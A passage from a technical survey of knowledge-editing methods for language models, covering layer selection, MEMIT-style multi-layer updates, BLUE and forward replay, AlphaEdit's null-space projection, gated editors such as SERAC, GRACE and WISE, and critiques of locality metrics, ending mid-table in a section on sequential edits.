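The golden layer also depends on the measure used. For GPT-2 XL, reliability was highest within layers 15 to 19 on every dataset, while locality was always highest at layer 47, the last layer. An edit there comes after the last attention layer and probably does very little, so it leaves other answers unchanged. Users of the method therefore have to decide how much weight to give reliability and locality before choosing a layer.

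Searching every layer takes a long time, so Datta and colleagues looked for shortcuts. One is to search on a tenth of the dataset and use the winning layer for the rest, which usually cost less than two points of reliability. Their gradient method needs no edits at all. Let $g_L$ be the gradient of the loss on the old answer with respect to the MLP weights in layer $L$, and let $g'_L$ be the gradient for the new answer. The score for the layer is

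$$\phi_L = g_L^{\top} g'_L,$$

summed over a sample of requests. The method discards layers whose scores are outliers and picks the highest of the rest.

Datta and colleagues justify the score by the size of the weight change. To a first approximation, the smallest change that lowers the loss on the new answer by $\delta$ has the length $\delta / \|g'_L\|$. Since $\phi_L$ is at most $\|g_L\|\,\|g'_L\|$, it follows for a positive score that

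$$\frac{\delta}{\|g'_L\|} \;\le\; \frac{\delta\,\|g_L\|}{\phi_L}.$$

A high score thus guarantees that a fairly small change is enough. But the left side is the exact length of that change and does not involve the old answer, so if a small change were the only aim, the method could pick the layer with the largest $\|g'_L\|$. Datta and colleagues report that using only the new answer's gradient worked less well, so the old answer must help for a reason the derivation leaves out.

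The estimate runs 30 to 60 times faster than the full search. On average, it beat causal tracing by only about 2% on a score that combines all the measures. On WikiBio, it closed less than half of the gap between tracing and the best single layer, and with the EMMET method, tracing gave the better combined score.

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-Driven Adaptive Locating for Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, argue that a fixed choice of layer ignores differences in how a model represents different facts. Their method, FiDAL, chooses layers for each edit by Fisher information, which measures how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to small changes in a weight. FiDAL estimates this information from a brief trial with low-rank changes to the weights. They report that FiDAL improved both the success of edits and the preservation of other knowledge with several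 editing methods.

Hase and colleagues ruled out tracing as a guide to individual edits, but not every other guide, so FiDAL is consistent with their findings. FiDAL conflicts more directly with the golden-layer results, which leave little room to improve reliability on the standard datasets. But those results compare fixed and per-edit choices of layer only on reliability. Choosing a layer for each edit could still improve locality, because a single layer may suit some subjects much better than others.

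### The best layer depends on the method

It is hard to measure everything an edit changes in a real model, because nobody has a full list of the facts it has stored. In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) therefore trained a small transformer, with six blocks and 31 million parameters, entirely on invented facts. Its basic training set contains 120,000 subjects with six attributes each, and each attribute takes one of 400 values. Subjects, attributes and values share no tokens, so overlapping wording cannot accidentally connect two facts. The trained model recalled about 95% of the facts, and the researchers could check the unedited ones after every edit.

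They fine-tuned every subset of the six blocks, training on the edited facts together with others that should stay the same. For a single edit, changing the MLP or the attention part of any one block was enough. For ten edits at once, the choice of block affected how well the model retained the other facts. Training the first or last MLP layer, or the last attention layer, worked best. ROME, by contrast, worked well only in the first block.

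A likely reason is that the two methods act at different tokens. ROME writes its change at the subject, and attention in later blocks must carry it to the end of the prompt. Fine-tuning can also change what a layer does at the end of the prompt, where a late block is close to the output and few other computations depend on it. The layer search for fine-tuning described earlier partly fits this explanation, because capability tended to hold up best when later layers were edited, but generality peaked in early layers.

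Iofinova and Alistarh also ran a version of causal tracing that swaps in another subject instead of adding noise. At the subject's tokens, the first MLP layer mattered most, which matches the best block to edit with ROME. At a later token, all the other MLP layers had influence, so tracing did not single out the last blocks, where fine-tuning did well.

This agreement with ROME is compatible with the failure that Hase and colleagues found. They compared individual facts, whereas Iofinova and Alistarh compared the average pattern with the average success of edits. In the small model, the pattern was nearly the same for all six attributes, so there was little variation between facts to predict. An average can help identify a reasonable region of the network to edit even if the trace of a single fact does not help predict the best layer for that fact.

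The best block to edit is probably different in larger models. In GPT-2 XL, ROME works best at layers about a third of the way up, not at the bottom. In the small model, a subject is always two tokens with fixed roles, which one attention layer can combine. Real names are longer and more ambiguous, so a larger model may need more layers to identify the subject.

### Dividing one change among several layers

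Editing a single layer often cannot produce the whole change, because the preservation term in MEMIT's formula limits the edit. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay*, using Llama 3 8B and a batch of 2,000 CounterFact edits. When they edited only layer 8, 55% of the distance between the hidden state and its target remained.

MEMIT and most of its successors therefore use several layers, and they set the targets by what Liu and colleagues call backward spreading. Suppose the layers are 4 to 8:

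1. Search for the target hidden state $t_8$ at the end of layer 8, and compute the gap $r = t_8 - h_8$.
2. Edit layer 4 so that its output at the decisive token changes by $r/5$.
3. Run the model again to see how large the gap at layer 8 still is.
4. Edit layer 5 to supply a quarter of the new gap, layer 6 a third, layer 7 half, and layer 8 all that remains.

This requires only one search by gradient descent. But it treats a change at layer 4 as if it would arrive at layer 8 unaltered. Since the hidden state is a running sum, the change itself does persist. The layers in between also respond to it and add contributions of their own. For a small change $\delta$ at layer $l$, the effect at the last edited layer is approximately

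$$J\delta = \delta + B\delta,$$

where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives between the two layers and $B$ collects the responses of the layers in between. If those layers did not respond, $B$ would be zero and backward spreading would be exact.

Liu and colleagues state precisely when the method is justified. The effect points in the direction of the gap only if $\delta$ is an eigenvector of $J$ with a positive eigenvalue, which means that $J$ stretches or shrinks $\delta$ without turning it. There is no reason to expect this, because $J$ depends only on the layers in between, while the gap also depends on all the layers before and after them. A weaker condition ensures at least some progress. If the symmetric part of $J$, $(J + J^{\top})/2$, is positive definite, then

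$$\delta^{\top}J\delta = \delta^{\top}\,\frac{J + J^{\top}}{2}\,\delta > 0,$$

so the effect and the intended change are less than 90 degrees apart.

Their measurements on Llama 3 8B show how far apart the two really are. The first row below gives the cosine of the angle between the change made at each layer and its effect at layer 8. The other rows give the size of the gap at layer 8 after each edit, as a percentage of the original gap:

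| | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cosine | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Gap, each layer gets a share | 96 | 91 | 83 | 69 | 36 |
| Gap, each layer gets all of it | 119 | 90 | 74 | 56 | 23 |

A cosine of 0.34 corresponds to an angle of about 70 degrees. That is far from random, since two random directions in a space with 4,096 dimensions are almost exactly perpendicular, but it severely limits what layer 4 can achieve. If the effect has length $s$ relative to the gap, the new gap has the relative length

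$$\sqrt{1 - 2s\cos\alpha + s^2}.$$

With $\cos\alpha = 0.34$, the best step, $s = 0.34$, leaves 94% of the gap, and any step longer than 0.68 widens it. The measured values agree with this. A one-fifth share left 96% of the gap, and an attempt to close the whole gap at layer 4 increased it to 119% of its original size.

Giving each layer the entire remaining gap still ended closer to the target, with 23% of the gap left instead of 36%. Dividing the gap into shares therefore protects against overshooting at the early layers but leaves capacity unused at the later ones. It also makes the five layers contribute very unevenly, even though the shares are equal. The first four together close 31% of the gap, and layer 8 alone closes another 33%.

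### Editing only the first and last layers

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing*, had noticed a year before that the early layers' shares had little effect. They added each layer's share to its MLP output, without changing any weights, and measured how much the probability of the new answer rose. The rise was below 0.1 at the first edited layer in all three models they tested, and close to 1 at the last. When they instead searched for a separate target at each layer, the rise was close to 1 at every edited layer.

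That comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem, because a one-fifth share is not meant to produce the answer alone. Even in the right direction, a fifth of the change might raise the probability very little. The cosines that Liu and colleagues measured are better evidence that the direction itself is wrong.

Li and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the error in a layer's weight change, and this limit grows with the layer's distance from the last edited layer. They acknowledge that a growing limit does not prove a growing error. Their argument is less convincing when they extend it to long sequences of edits, because the quantity that increases with each edit appears inside a matrix inverse, where it would tend to reduce the limit. But in their experiments, the disadvantage of spreading edits over several layers did increase with the number of edits.

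Searching for a target at every layer would take longer, and Li and colleagues found that most of those searches were unnecessary. In Llama 3 8B, the first edited layer needed 25 steps of gradient descent, the second 11, the third fewer than one on average, and the last two none, because editing the first two had already made the new answer likely enough. Their method, BLUE, therefore edits only the first and last of the usual layers and runs a separate search for each. The evidence for choosing that pair is a comparison on Llama 3 8B, in which layers 4 and 8 worked best with all four methods. The step counts alone do not support the choice, since they come from editing neighbouring layers in order.

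The benefit depended heavily on the method that BLUE modified. These are results after 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100, by the dataset's lenient standard:

| Method | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| MEMIT with BLUE | 99.6 | 94.1 | 83.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |
| AlphaEdit with BLUE | 99.9 | 97.3 | 75.2 |

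Li and colleagues report an average improvement of 35.6%, but most of it comes from methods that broke down on Llama 3 without BLUE. AlphaEdit improved by 0.03% to 4%, depending on the model.

With 10,000 edits in one batch, BLUE raised MEMIT's generality on GPT-J from 87.1% to 97.4% but lowered its locality from 74.1% to 64.9%. The pattern was the same on Llama 3, with a smaller loss of locality. Part of BLUE's effect therefore probably comes from making the edit stronger, which a smaller $\lambda$ would also do.

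### Setting the target first and running forward

Two separate searches can produce targets that do not fit together. Many different hidden states lead to the answer "English", and the state that the search finds at layer 8 need not be one that the new state at layer 4 would lead to. Liu and colleagues avoid this with forward replay:

1. Search for the target at the *first* edited layer, with the rest of the network computing as usual.
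2. Put this target in place at the decisive token and run the model forward.
3. Record the hidden state at that token after each later edited layer, and use it as the target there.
4. Edit the layers in order with MEMIT's formula or a similar one.

The targets are compatible because they all come from a single run that ends in the desired answer. This adds one pass through four layers, which takes negligible compute compared with the search.

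If the edit to layer 4 reached its target exactly, the later layers would need no edits, because the recorded states would follow automatically. The later edits only make up for what the preservation term prevents at layer 4. The measured gap at layer 8 fell to 37% after the first edit, then to 15%, 8%, 5% and finally 3%. This 3% and MEMIT's 36% measure how close each method came to its own target, and the targets are different states, so the figures can't be compared as distances to the same state.

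The correction at later layers is also slightly inexact. In the run that supplies the targets, the tokens after the name attend to the fully changed state. In the edited model, they attend to a state that layer 4 has only partly changed, and editing the decisive token at layer 5 cannot change the information already copied to them.

Representation matching doesn't require a search for compatible targets. Running the target input through the original network gives its state after every layer, and these states are compatible because they come from the same forward pass.

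Liu and colleagues compared the methods on Llama 3 8B with 2,000 edits in one batch. Reliability and generality here require the model to produce the exact answer in its own free text. Locality is how well the model's top prediction on other prompts agrees with its prediction before the edit:

| Method | CounterFact: reliability | Generality | Locality | ZsRE: reliability | Generality | Locality |
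| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 8 only | 59.7 | 21.0 | 80.5 | 67.2 | 59.0 | 43.3 |
| MEMIT | 94.3 | 48.0 | 77.5 | 82.0 | 72.6 | 45.3 |
| BLUE | 96.9 | 60.1 | 81.0 | 85.6 | 78.2 | 66.7 |
| Forward replay | 99.8 | 61.0 | 82.7 | 93.0 | 84.3 | 75.6 |

Both remedies improve on MEMIT in every column. Forward replay clearly outperforms BLUE on ZsRE and slightly outperforms it on CounterFact. The order is less consistent on GPT-J, where BLUE has higher generality on CounterFact (69.2% against 65.7%) and marginally higher generality on ZsRE. Forward replay also improves AlphaEdit and two other methods on Llama 3, raising AlphaEdit's generality on CounterFact from 44.4% to 59.1%.

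BLUE improves locality here but reduced it in the batches of 10,000. The two studies differ in the number of edits and in how they measure locality, and it is unclear which difference explains the opposite results. Liu and colleagues object that BLUE doubles the work of computing targets, but Li and colleagues measured shorter editing times with BLUE in all but one of their comparisons. This is probably because BLUE changes two matrices instead of five or six, and its second search starts from a model that is already more likely to give the new answer.

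Forward replay places most of the change in the first edited layer, where unrelated inputs may be harder to separate. Locality did not decline in these tests, and Liu and colleagues suggest that concentrating an edit in earlier layers may even help preserve other behaviour. But they used the default layers set in a public code library, which earlier researchers had chosen for backward spreading, and they leave open how the change should be divided among layers.

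## Keeping other behaviour unchanged, and measuring it

MEMIT limits an edit's side effects by penalising changes on a sample of ordinary keys. AlphaEdit forbids changes in the directions those keys use most. Gated methods store edits outside the original weights and check for each input whether one applies.

### Penalising change on sampled keys

Let the columns of $K_0$ be the sampled keys. MEMIT's preservation term, the covariance-weighted penalty from earlier, is then $\lambda\|\Delta K_0\|^2$ up to a constant. It penalizes changes to the outputs for these keys but doesn't prevent them, so an edit that is hard to fit can still shift those outputs. KLOD's penalties, which act on output probabilities, also allow such shifts.

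The disturbance depends on the target as well as the penalty. In a rank-one edit, the output for every other key moves along $r$, the change in the matrix's output that the edit requires. *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds $\lambda_1\|r\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of $r$'s entries weighted by $\lambda_1$, to the loss used to search for the target. This pushes small entries close to zero and leaves large ones mostly unchanged.

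After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen2.5 7B in one batch, the most likely next token stayed the same on 41.9% of prompts outside the edit scope with MEMIT, and on 70.0% with the extra penalty. Reliability, measured by exact match in free text, also rose from 92.3% to 99.9%. A more restricted target can make edits succeed more often because all the edits share one matrix. Two rank-one changes $r_a v_a^{\top}$ and $r_b v_b^{\top}$ have the inner product $(r_a^{\top}r_b)(v_a^{\top}v_b)$, so they interfere less when $r_a$ and $r_b$ overlap less. The extra penalty cut the average overlap by more than half.

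### Allowing change only in unused directions

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, replace the price with a prohibition. They look for a weight change with $\Delta K_0 = 0$, which would leave the matrix's output for every sampled key exactly as it was. The derivation starts from the eigenvectors $u_i$ of $K_0K_0^{\top}$. The eigenvalue for $u_i$ is

$$\mu_i = u_i^{\top}K_0K_0^{\top}u_i = \|K_0^{\top}u_i\|^2,$$

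the sum of the squared components of the sampled keys along $u_i$. If $\mu_i = 0$, no sampled key uses that direction at all. The unused directions together form the null space. Let $\hat U$ contain the eigenvectors that span it, and set

$$P = \hat U\hat U^{\top}, \qquad \Delta = \tilde\Delta P.$$

The projection $P$ removes every used direction from a vector, so $PK_0 = 0$ and hence $\Delta K_0 = \tilde\Delta PK_0 = 0$ for any choice of $\tilde\Delta$. The edit can then concentrate on the new answer. For one edit with the key $k$, the smallest change that achieves $\Delta k = r$ is

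$$\Delta = \frac{r\,(Pk)^{\top}}{\|Pk\|^2}.$$

In the worked example for ROME, the edited key was $(1,1)$ and the output had to change by $r = (0,2)$. Suppose that the only protected key is $(1,0)$. Then

$$K_0K_0^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad Pk = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

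The edited key gets its full change, and the output for $(1,0)$ does not move. However, the edit now depends entirely on the second feature, so any other key that contains this feature moves further than it did under ROME. These are the squared shifts for the same ordinary keys as before, four-fifths of which contain only the first feature:

| Second row of $\Delta$ | Common key | Rare key | Average |
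| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $(0.4, 1.6)$, ROME | 0.8 | 12.8 | 3.2 |
| $(0, 2)$, projection | 0 | 20 | 4 |

The projection protects the common direction completely, at the cost of a larger average disturbance.

If the sample contains only $(1,0)$, the change $(0,2)$ satisfies the edit and makes the penalty $\lambda\|\Delta K_0\|^2$ zero, so MEMIT's formula also returns it, for any positive $\lambda$. For a single edit, the two approaches differ only when no change can satisfy the edit with zero penalty.

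### When the edited key lies in the protected directions

If the edited key is $(1,0)$, or any other linear combination of protected keys, then $Pk = 0$ and no permitted change affects its output. A key close to such a combination can be edited, but only with a large change. For the key $(1, 0.1)$, the projection leaves only $(0, 0.1)$, so the second row of $\Delta$ has to be $(0, 20)$, which greatly changes the output for every other key with the second feature.

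AlphaEdit's full formula avoids such large changes by adding a penalty $\lambda\|\Delta\|^2$ on the size of the weight change. A single edit then achieves the fraction

$$\frac{\|Pk\|^2}{\|Pk\|^2 + \lambda}$$

of the wanted change. At $\lambda = 1$, this is one half for the key $(1,1)$ and about 1% for $(1,0.1)$. The edit no longer does great damage, but it barely works.

*On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) identifies the same weakness, though it describes AlphaEdit slightly differently, as multiplying MEMIT's finished update by $P$. In the example, projecting ROME's finished update would turn $(0.4, 1.6)$ into $(0, 1.6)$ and lose a fifth of the edit. Fang and colleagues instead solve for the best change within the permitted directions, which makes up for that loss when enough of the key lies in those directions.

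### The null space in practice

Keys in Llama 3 8B have 14,336 entries each, so 100,000 sampled keys normally span the whole space, and the exact null space contains only the zero vector. Fang and colleagues therefore count a direction as unused if its eigenvalue is below 0.01.

Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, measured the error this approximation causes by comparing the matrix's outputs for the sampled keys before and after up to 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B. The difference should have stayed at zero, but it grew as the edits accumulated and was often larger than with MEMIT. Their method keeps the projection but puts the penalty on sampled keys back into the objective.

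The cut-off may also protect far fewer directions than the name "null space" suggests. In *FisherEdit*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that only a few dozen directions in an edited layer of Llama 3 8B exceeded the cut-off, so the default $P$ was almost the identity matrix. When they switched off the projection but kept the penalty on the size of the weight change, reliability, generality and locality hardly changed over most of the range of $\lambda$. Changing $\lambda$ had a large effect on all three.

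This fits the leakage that Liu, Liu and Li measured. With $P$ close to the identity, AlphaEdit's treatment of ordinary keys reduces to a plain penalty on weight size, which ignores how often the keys use each direction. When Yang and colleagues forbade more directions by using a stricter cut-off, locality improved but reliability and generality dropped sharply, presumably because the edited keys needed some of those directions too. Their diagnosis may not apply to every model, because the cut-off is a fixed number and a model with larger keys would have more directions above it.

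The scores on neighbouring subjects also show that the protection is partial. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran the original experiments with 2,000 CounterFact edits and got almost the same results as Fang and colleagues. On Llama 3 8B, reliability was 99.3%, but locality fell from 89.5% to 69.0%. On GPT-J, locality fell from 83.4% to 75.7%. AlphaEdit still preserved more than the other methods in the original comparison, so the drop is more a reason to doubt the guarantee than to reject the method.

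AlphaEdit failed on Gemma-2 2B, with 45.3% reliability and 55.2% locality. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the normalisation this model applies after each MLP layer breaks the assumptions behind the projection. The normalisation could well interfere with the search for the target, but it cannot undo the projection's protection, because an MLP output that the edit leaves unchanged is still the same after normalisation.

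Yang and colleagues' own method penalises each weight according to its importance:

$$\lambda\sum_{i,j}F_{ij}\,\Delta_{ij}^2, \qquad F_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\partial L_t}{\partial W_{ij}}\right)^2.$$

Here $L_t$ is the model's loss on one of 1,000 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, and $F$ estimates the diagonal of the Fisher information. If the changes are small and interactions between weights matter little, half of this sum (without $\lambda$) approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and edited models' predictions. The penalty is therefore meant to limit changes in the model's output, whereas MEMIT's penalty limits changes only in the output of one matrix.

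After 1,000 sequential CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, locality was 75.7% with this penalty, 73.3% with AlphaEdit, and 72.2% with equal weight on every entry. On the other two models, locality improved over AlphaEdit by less than one point, although generality on Qwen2.5 7B rose from 64.2% to 71.1%. Importance weighting therefore helps, but most of the protection comes from keeping the weight change small.

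### Leaving the weights alone

A gate can keep outputs exactly as they were before the edit, which neither a penalty nor an approximate projection can do, because the original network processes any input the gate rejects. The edit's success then depends on whether the gate accepts the inputs the edit is meant to change and rejects the others.

SERAC, which Mitchell and colleagues introduced in their 2022 paper on memory-based editing, has three parts: a list of edits in plain text, a scope classifier, and a small second language model called the counterfactual model. For a new input $x$, it works as follows:

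1. The classifier estimates, for each stored edit, the probability that $x$ falls within its scope.
2. SERAC picks the edit with the highest probability.
3. If that probability is at least 0.5, the counterfactual model receives the edit together with $x$ and produces the answer.
4. Otherwise the original model answers.

Mitchell and colleagues train the classifier on pairs of an edit and an input, some in scope and some not. They separately train the counterfactual model to answer correctly when given the edit as part of its input. Neither needs access to the weights of the model being edited, so the same classifier and counterfactual model can be used with several models. In the faster version, the classifier turns the edit and the input into one vector each and measures the distance between them.

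The hard cases are inputs just inside or just outside an edit's scope. One test edit changes the class of the ship USS Lawrence. A true-or-false question that names another class for the same ship is in scope, even though its answer is "false" rather than the new class. A question about the class of USS Sumner is out of scope, even though its wording is almost the same as the edit's. SERAC far outperformed earlier editors on the harder tests, but it retrieves only one edit per input, so it has no direct way to answer a question that depends on two.

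GRACE, which Hartvigsen and colleagues introduced in 2023, puts the gate inside the network. At one layer it keeps a list of entries, each with a key, a value and a radius. The key is the hidden state that entered the layer at the end of the edit prompt, and gradient descent finds a value that makes the model give the new answer. When a later hidden state lies within the radius of the nearest key, GRACE replaces the layer's output with the stored value. Otherwise the layer computes as usual. If a new edit falls inside an existing radius and has the same answer, GRACE can enlarge the radius. If the answers conflict, it shrinks the old radius and adds a new entry, so that the two regions don't overlap.

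WISE, from 2024, stores edits in a copy of one MLP matrix. It trains the copy $W'$ on the new answers, keeps the original $W$, and chooses between them by the size of

$$\|(W' - W)k\|.$$

This is how much the layer's output would change for the key $k$, the same quantity that MEMIT penalises for sampled keys. WISE's training raises this value for edit prompts and lowers it for sampled unrelated prompts. The layer then uses the copy only if the value exceeds a threshold, which WISE takes from the lowest value among the edits. For long sequences, WISE trains different groups of edits on different random subsets of the weights and merges the results.

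### How a gate's errors become errors of the edit

Suppose a gate opens for 90% of rewordings, and the stored edit gives the right answer in 95% of those cases. Generality is then about 86%, because the original model answers the other 10% of rewordings and usually gives the old answer. If the gate also opens for 2% of unrelated inputs, locality is at least 98%. Lowering the threshold for opening the gate raises generality but reduces locality.

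The risk to locality grows with the number of stored edits, because each one could wrongly open the gate for an unrelated input. If every edit had an independent 0.1% chance of doing this for a given unrelated input, 1,000 edits would open the gate for about 63% of such inputs. Real errors overlap, so the risk should grow more slowly than this.

Wang and Li (2024), in *MEMoE*, tested two of these gates after 1,000 edits to Llama 2 7B, made in batches of ten. They define locality as the share of unrelated inputs on which the prediction stays the same:

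| Method and dataset | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SERAC, ZsRE | 67.8 | 34.0 | 34.6 |
| SERAC, CounterFact | 20.2 | 14.1 | 34.9 |
| GRACE, ZsRE | 89.7 | 0.1 | 98.3 |
| GRACE, CounterFact | 74.4 | 1.0 | 96.7 |

GRACE's gate opened for the edit prompts and almost nothing else. Hidden states at the end of two differently worded prompts can be far apart even when the correct answer to both is Darrieux's mother tongue, so a small radius misses the rewording. SERAC's gate opened too often. It must have opened for at least 65% of the unrelated inputs, because a closed gate cannot change a prediction. This is much worse than in Mitchell and colleagues' own tests. SERAC's classifier is a trained network, so its errors probably depend heavily on whether its training edits resemble the ones in use. GRACE's results also vary. Its generality on ZsRE was 38.2% in batches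 of 30 edits with a reset after each batch.

WISE has failed in both directions. In a test by Liu and colleagues with 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, the most likely next token stayed the same on 97.7% of unrelated prompts, but reliability was only 18.0%, which suggests that the gate rarely opened. In Chen and colleagues' test on Qwen2.5 7B, the token stayed the same on only 25.0% of unrelated prompts, and reliability was still low, at 28.0%. Both teams made all the edits in a single batch, whereas WISE's designers had long sequences in mind, so neither result may show it at its best. (How gated methods fare when a model writes freely is a matter for the section on testing new facts.)

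### What the usual locality tests measure

Suresh and Hariharan's results give reason to be cautious about locality scores. A measure of how well behaviour has stayed the same should be at its maximum before any edit, but after 2,000 ZsRE edits with AlphaEdit, locality was higher than before editing on all three original models. On Qwen2.5 3B it rose from 37.2% to 46.3%.

The usual tests look only at the edited model and do not compare it with the original. On ZsRE, researchers ask an unrelated question, such as who played Desmond Doss's father in the film *Hacksaw Ridge*, and compare the edited model's prediction with the dataset's answer, Hugo Weaving. The strictest version requires the whole answer to match. The common version uses teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer and counts how many of the next tokens it predicts correctly. On CounterFact,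 the test checks only whether the old answer is still more probable than the new one for neighbouring subjects, such as Montesquieu after the Darrieux edit.

In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, from January 2026, Liu and colleagues checked how these tests treat a model that nobody has edited. They asked Llama 3 8B Instruct 2,000 locality questions from each dataset, and another language model judged whether each response agreed with the dataset's answer. On ZsRE, only 33% did. The scores on the two groups were as follows:

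| Test | Model agreed with the dataset | Model disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ZsRE, exact match | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| ZsRE, token accuracy | 40.6 | 37.6 |
| CounterFact, exact match | 35.7 | 0.0 |
| CounterFact, old answer beats new | 97.6 | 81.2 |

Exact match is far too strict for ZsRE. The model could answer these questions, but it may have written "MIT" for "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" or begun with a full sentence, as chat models often do. The 0.5% therefore probably reflects the format of its answers more than its knowledge.

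Token accuracy has almost no relation to knowledge here, since it was only three points lower on questions that the model got wrong. Much of this is due to teacher forcing, because once the test has supplied "Massachusetts", a model can predict "Institute of Technology" without knowing where anyone works. The comparison on CounterFact also passes most facts that the model did not know. A fact passes if the model assigns a higher probability to the old answer than to one particular alternative, perhaps because the old answer is a more common phrase.

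The comparison is also weak when an edit badly damages the model, because a model that outputs nonsense will rank the two answers more or less at random and still score around 50%. Gemma-2's 55.2% after AlphaEdit is therefore close to what a ruined model would get, and does not show that it kept more than half of its facts.

### Comparing outputs before and after the edit

Liu and colleagues propose dropping the dataset's answers and comparing the two models directly. For a question $q$ outside the edit scope, they take each model's probabilities for the token that follows the question and compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence

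$$D_{KL}\bigl(p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid q)\,\|\,p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid q)\bigr).$$

This is zero if nothing has changed. They add a measure that is easier to read, the overlap between the $k$ most likely tokens before and after the edit:

$$\frac{|S_k(q,\theta)\cap S_k(q,\theta')|}{k}.$$

If four of the five most likely tokens before the edit are still in the top five afterwards, the overlap is 80%. An unedited model always scores 100%, regardless of how accurate its predictions are. The test does not require teacher forcing.

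To compare the old and new measures, they made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B with MEMIT and varied the weight $\lambda$ of the preservation term by a factor of 10,000. The table gives each dataset's usual score beside the share of questions with the same most likely token ($k = 1$):

| $\lambda$ | CounterFact: old beats new | CounterFact: same top token | ZsRE: token accuracy | ZsRE: same top token |
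| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No edit | 89.3 | 100 | 38.5 | 100 |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7 | 95.4 | 39.4 | 82.6 |
| 150,000 | 89.2 | 86.5 | 42.2 | 56.0 |
| 15,000 | 87.7 | 76.8 | 43.4 | 43.6 |
| 1,500 | 87.2 | 74.3 | 43.1 | 38.4 |
| 150 | 87.1 | 74.1 | 42.9 | 29.4 |

The usual score spans 2.6 points on CounterFact and 4.9 on ZsRE, while the new one spans 25.9 and 70.6. Liu and colleagues also calculate the rank correlation between each measure and the actual disturbance of the sampled keys, where 1 means the two rankings agree completely. The correlation is 1.00 for the divergence and every overlap measure, 0.87 for the CounterFact comparison, and 0.60 for token accuracy on ZsRE.

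The last figure makes token accuracy look better than it is, because the correlations are reported without their sign. In the table, token accuracy mostly rose as the preservation term became weaker. This is probably because 2,000 edits with short answers trained the model to give short answers, like those in the dataset. That would also explain why AlphaEdit seemed to improve locality.

The case against the CounterFact comparison is weaker. It ranked the settings in nearly the right order, and on two other models its correlation was 0.97 and 1.00. On Qwen2.5 7B, its scores also ranged over 17 points. Its main fault is that it can make large changes look small.

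The choice of measure alters the ranking of methods too. Liu and colleagues compared ten methods on Llama 3 8B, again with 2,000 edits in one batch. These are four of them, including PMET, a variant of MEMIT:

| Method | CounterFact: old beats new | CounterFact: same top token | ZsRE: token accuracy | ZsRE: same top token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MEMIT | 87.7 | 76.8 | 43.3 | 46.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 87.2 | 71.2 | 45.3 | 32.6 |
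| PMET | 83.9 | 61.2 | 47.8 | 13.1 |
| RLEdit | 49.2 | 2.6 | 36.7 | 1.7 |

On ZsRE, token accuracy ranks PMET above AlphaEdit and AlphaEdit above MEMIT. Ranking them by unchanged predictions reverses the order. RLEdit changed the top token on more than 97% of the CounterFact questions but still scored 49.2% on the usual test.

Chen and colleagues adopted the new measures in November 2026 and also found a larger divergence for AlphaEdit than for MEMIT, on both datasets and both models in their main comparison. On GPT-2 XL, more of AlphaEdit's edits succeeded than MEMIT's, so part of the extra divergence may result from stronger edits. These batch tests provide little evidence about long sequences of edits, for which Fang and colleagues designed AlphaEdit.

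The new measures are also limited, because they cover only the first token of the answer, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Two models may both begin with "The" and then name different actors. If the edited model instead begins with "Hugo" where the original began with "The", the top token has changed but the fact has not. If the edits did teach the model to answer briefly, some of the change on ZsRE is a harmless change of style. A large divergence is good evidence that behaviour has changed, but only other tests can show whether the change matters.

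Judging a measure by how closely it follows the preservation term is also somewhat circular. The term limits disturbance inside the network, so a divergence between outputs will naturally follow it more closely than a count of correct answers. The older scores' narrow range and wrong direction are stronger arguments against them, since neither depends on accepting the term as a standard.

### Inputs that nobody sampled

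All these tests estimate an average over chosen prompts. If none of 2,000 random prompts shows a changed answer, the true rate of change among prompts of that kind could still be as high as 0.15%, at 95% confidence. The result gives no such limit for other kinds of prompts, such as computer code or questions in a different language.

The two-feature example shows how a test can miss the worst damage. If all the test keys lie along $(1,0)$, the projected edit gets a perfect score, yet it shifts the output for $(0,1)$ by the full amount intended for the edited key. This is most likely when the test prompts resemble the sample behind the preservation term, because the edit has already moved its side effects away from those inputs. A gate prevents side effects on every input it rejects, but nobody can list those inputs in advance, so estimates of how often it opens wrongly also depend on samples.

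## Making many edits in one model

Most of the locality results above come from models edited in a single batch. In practice, facts change at different times, so maintainers have to edit weights that earlier edits have already changed. Methods that do little harm at first can ruin a model within a few thousand sequential edits.

### How small errors add up

Take a single output of the edited matrix, the number $w\cdot k$, where $w$ is one row of the matrix. Suppose the first edit must raise this output to 1 for the key $(1,0)$, and the second must lower it to −1 for the key $(1,2)$. The simplest rank-one update, which ignores the statistics of ordinary keys, gives these results:

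| | $w$ | Output for $(1,0)$ | Output for $(1,2)$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | $(0,0)$ | 0 | 0 |
| After the first edit | $(1,0)$ | 1 | 1 |
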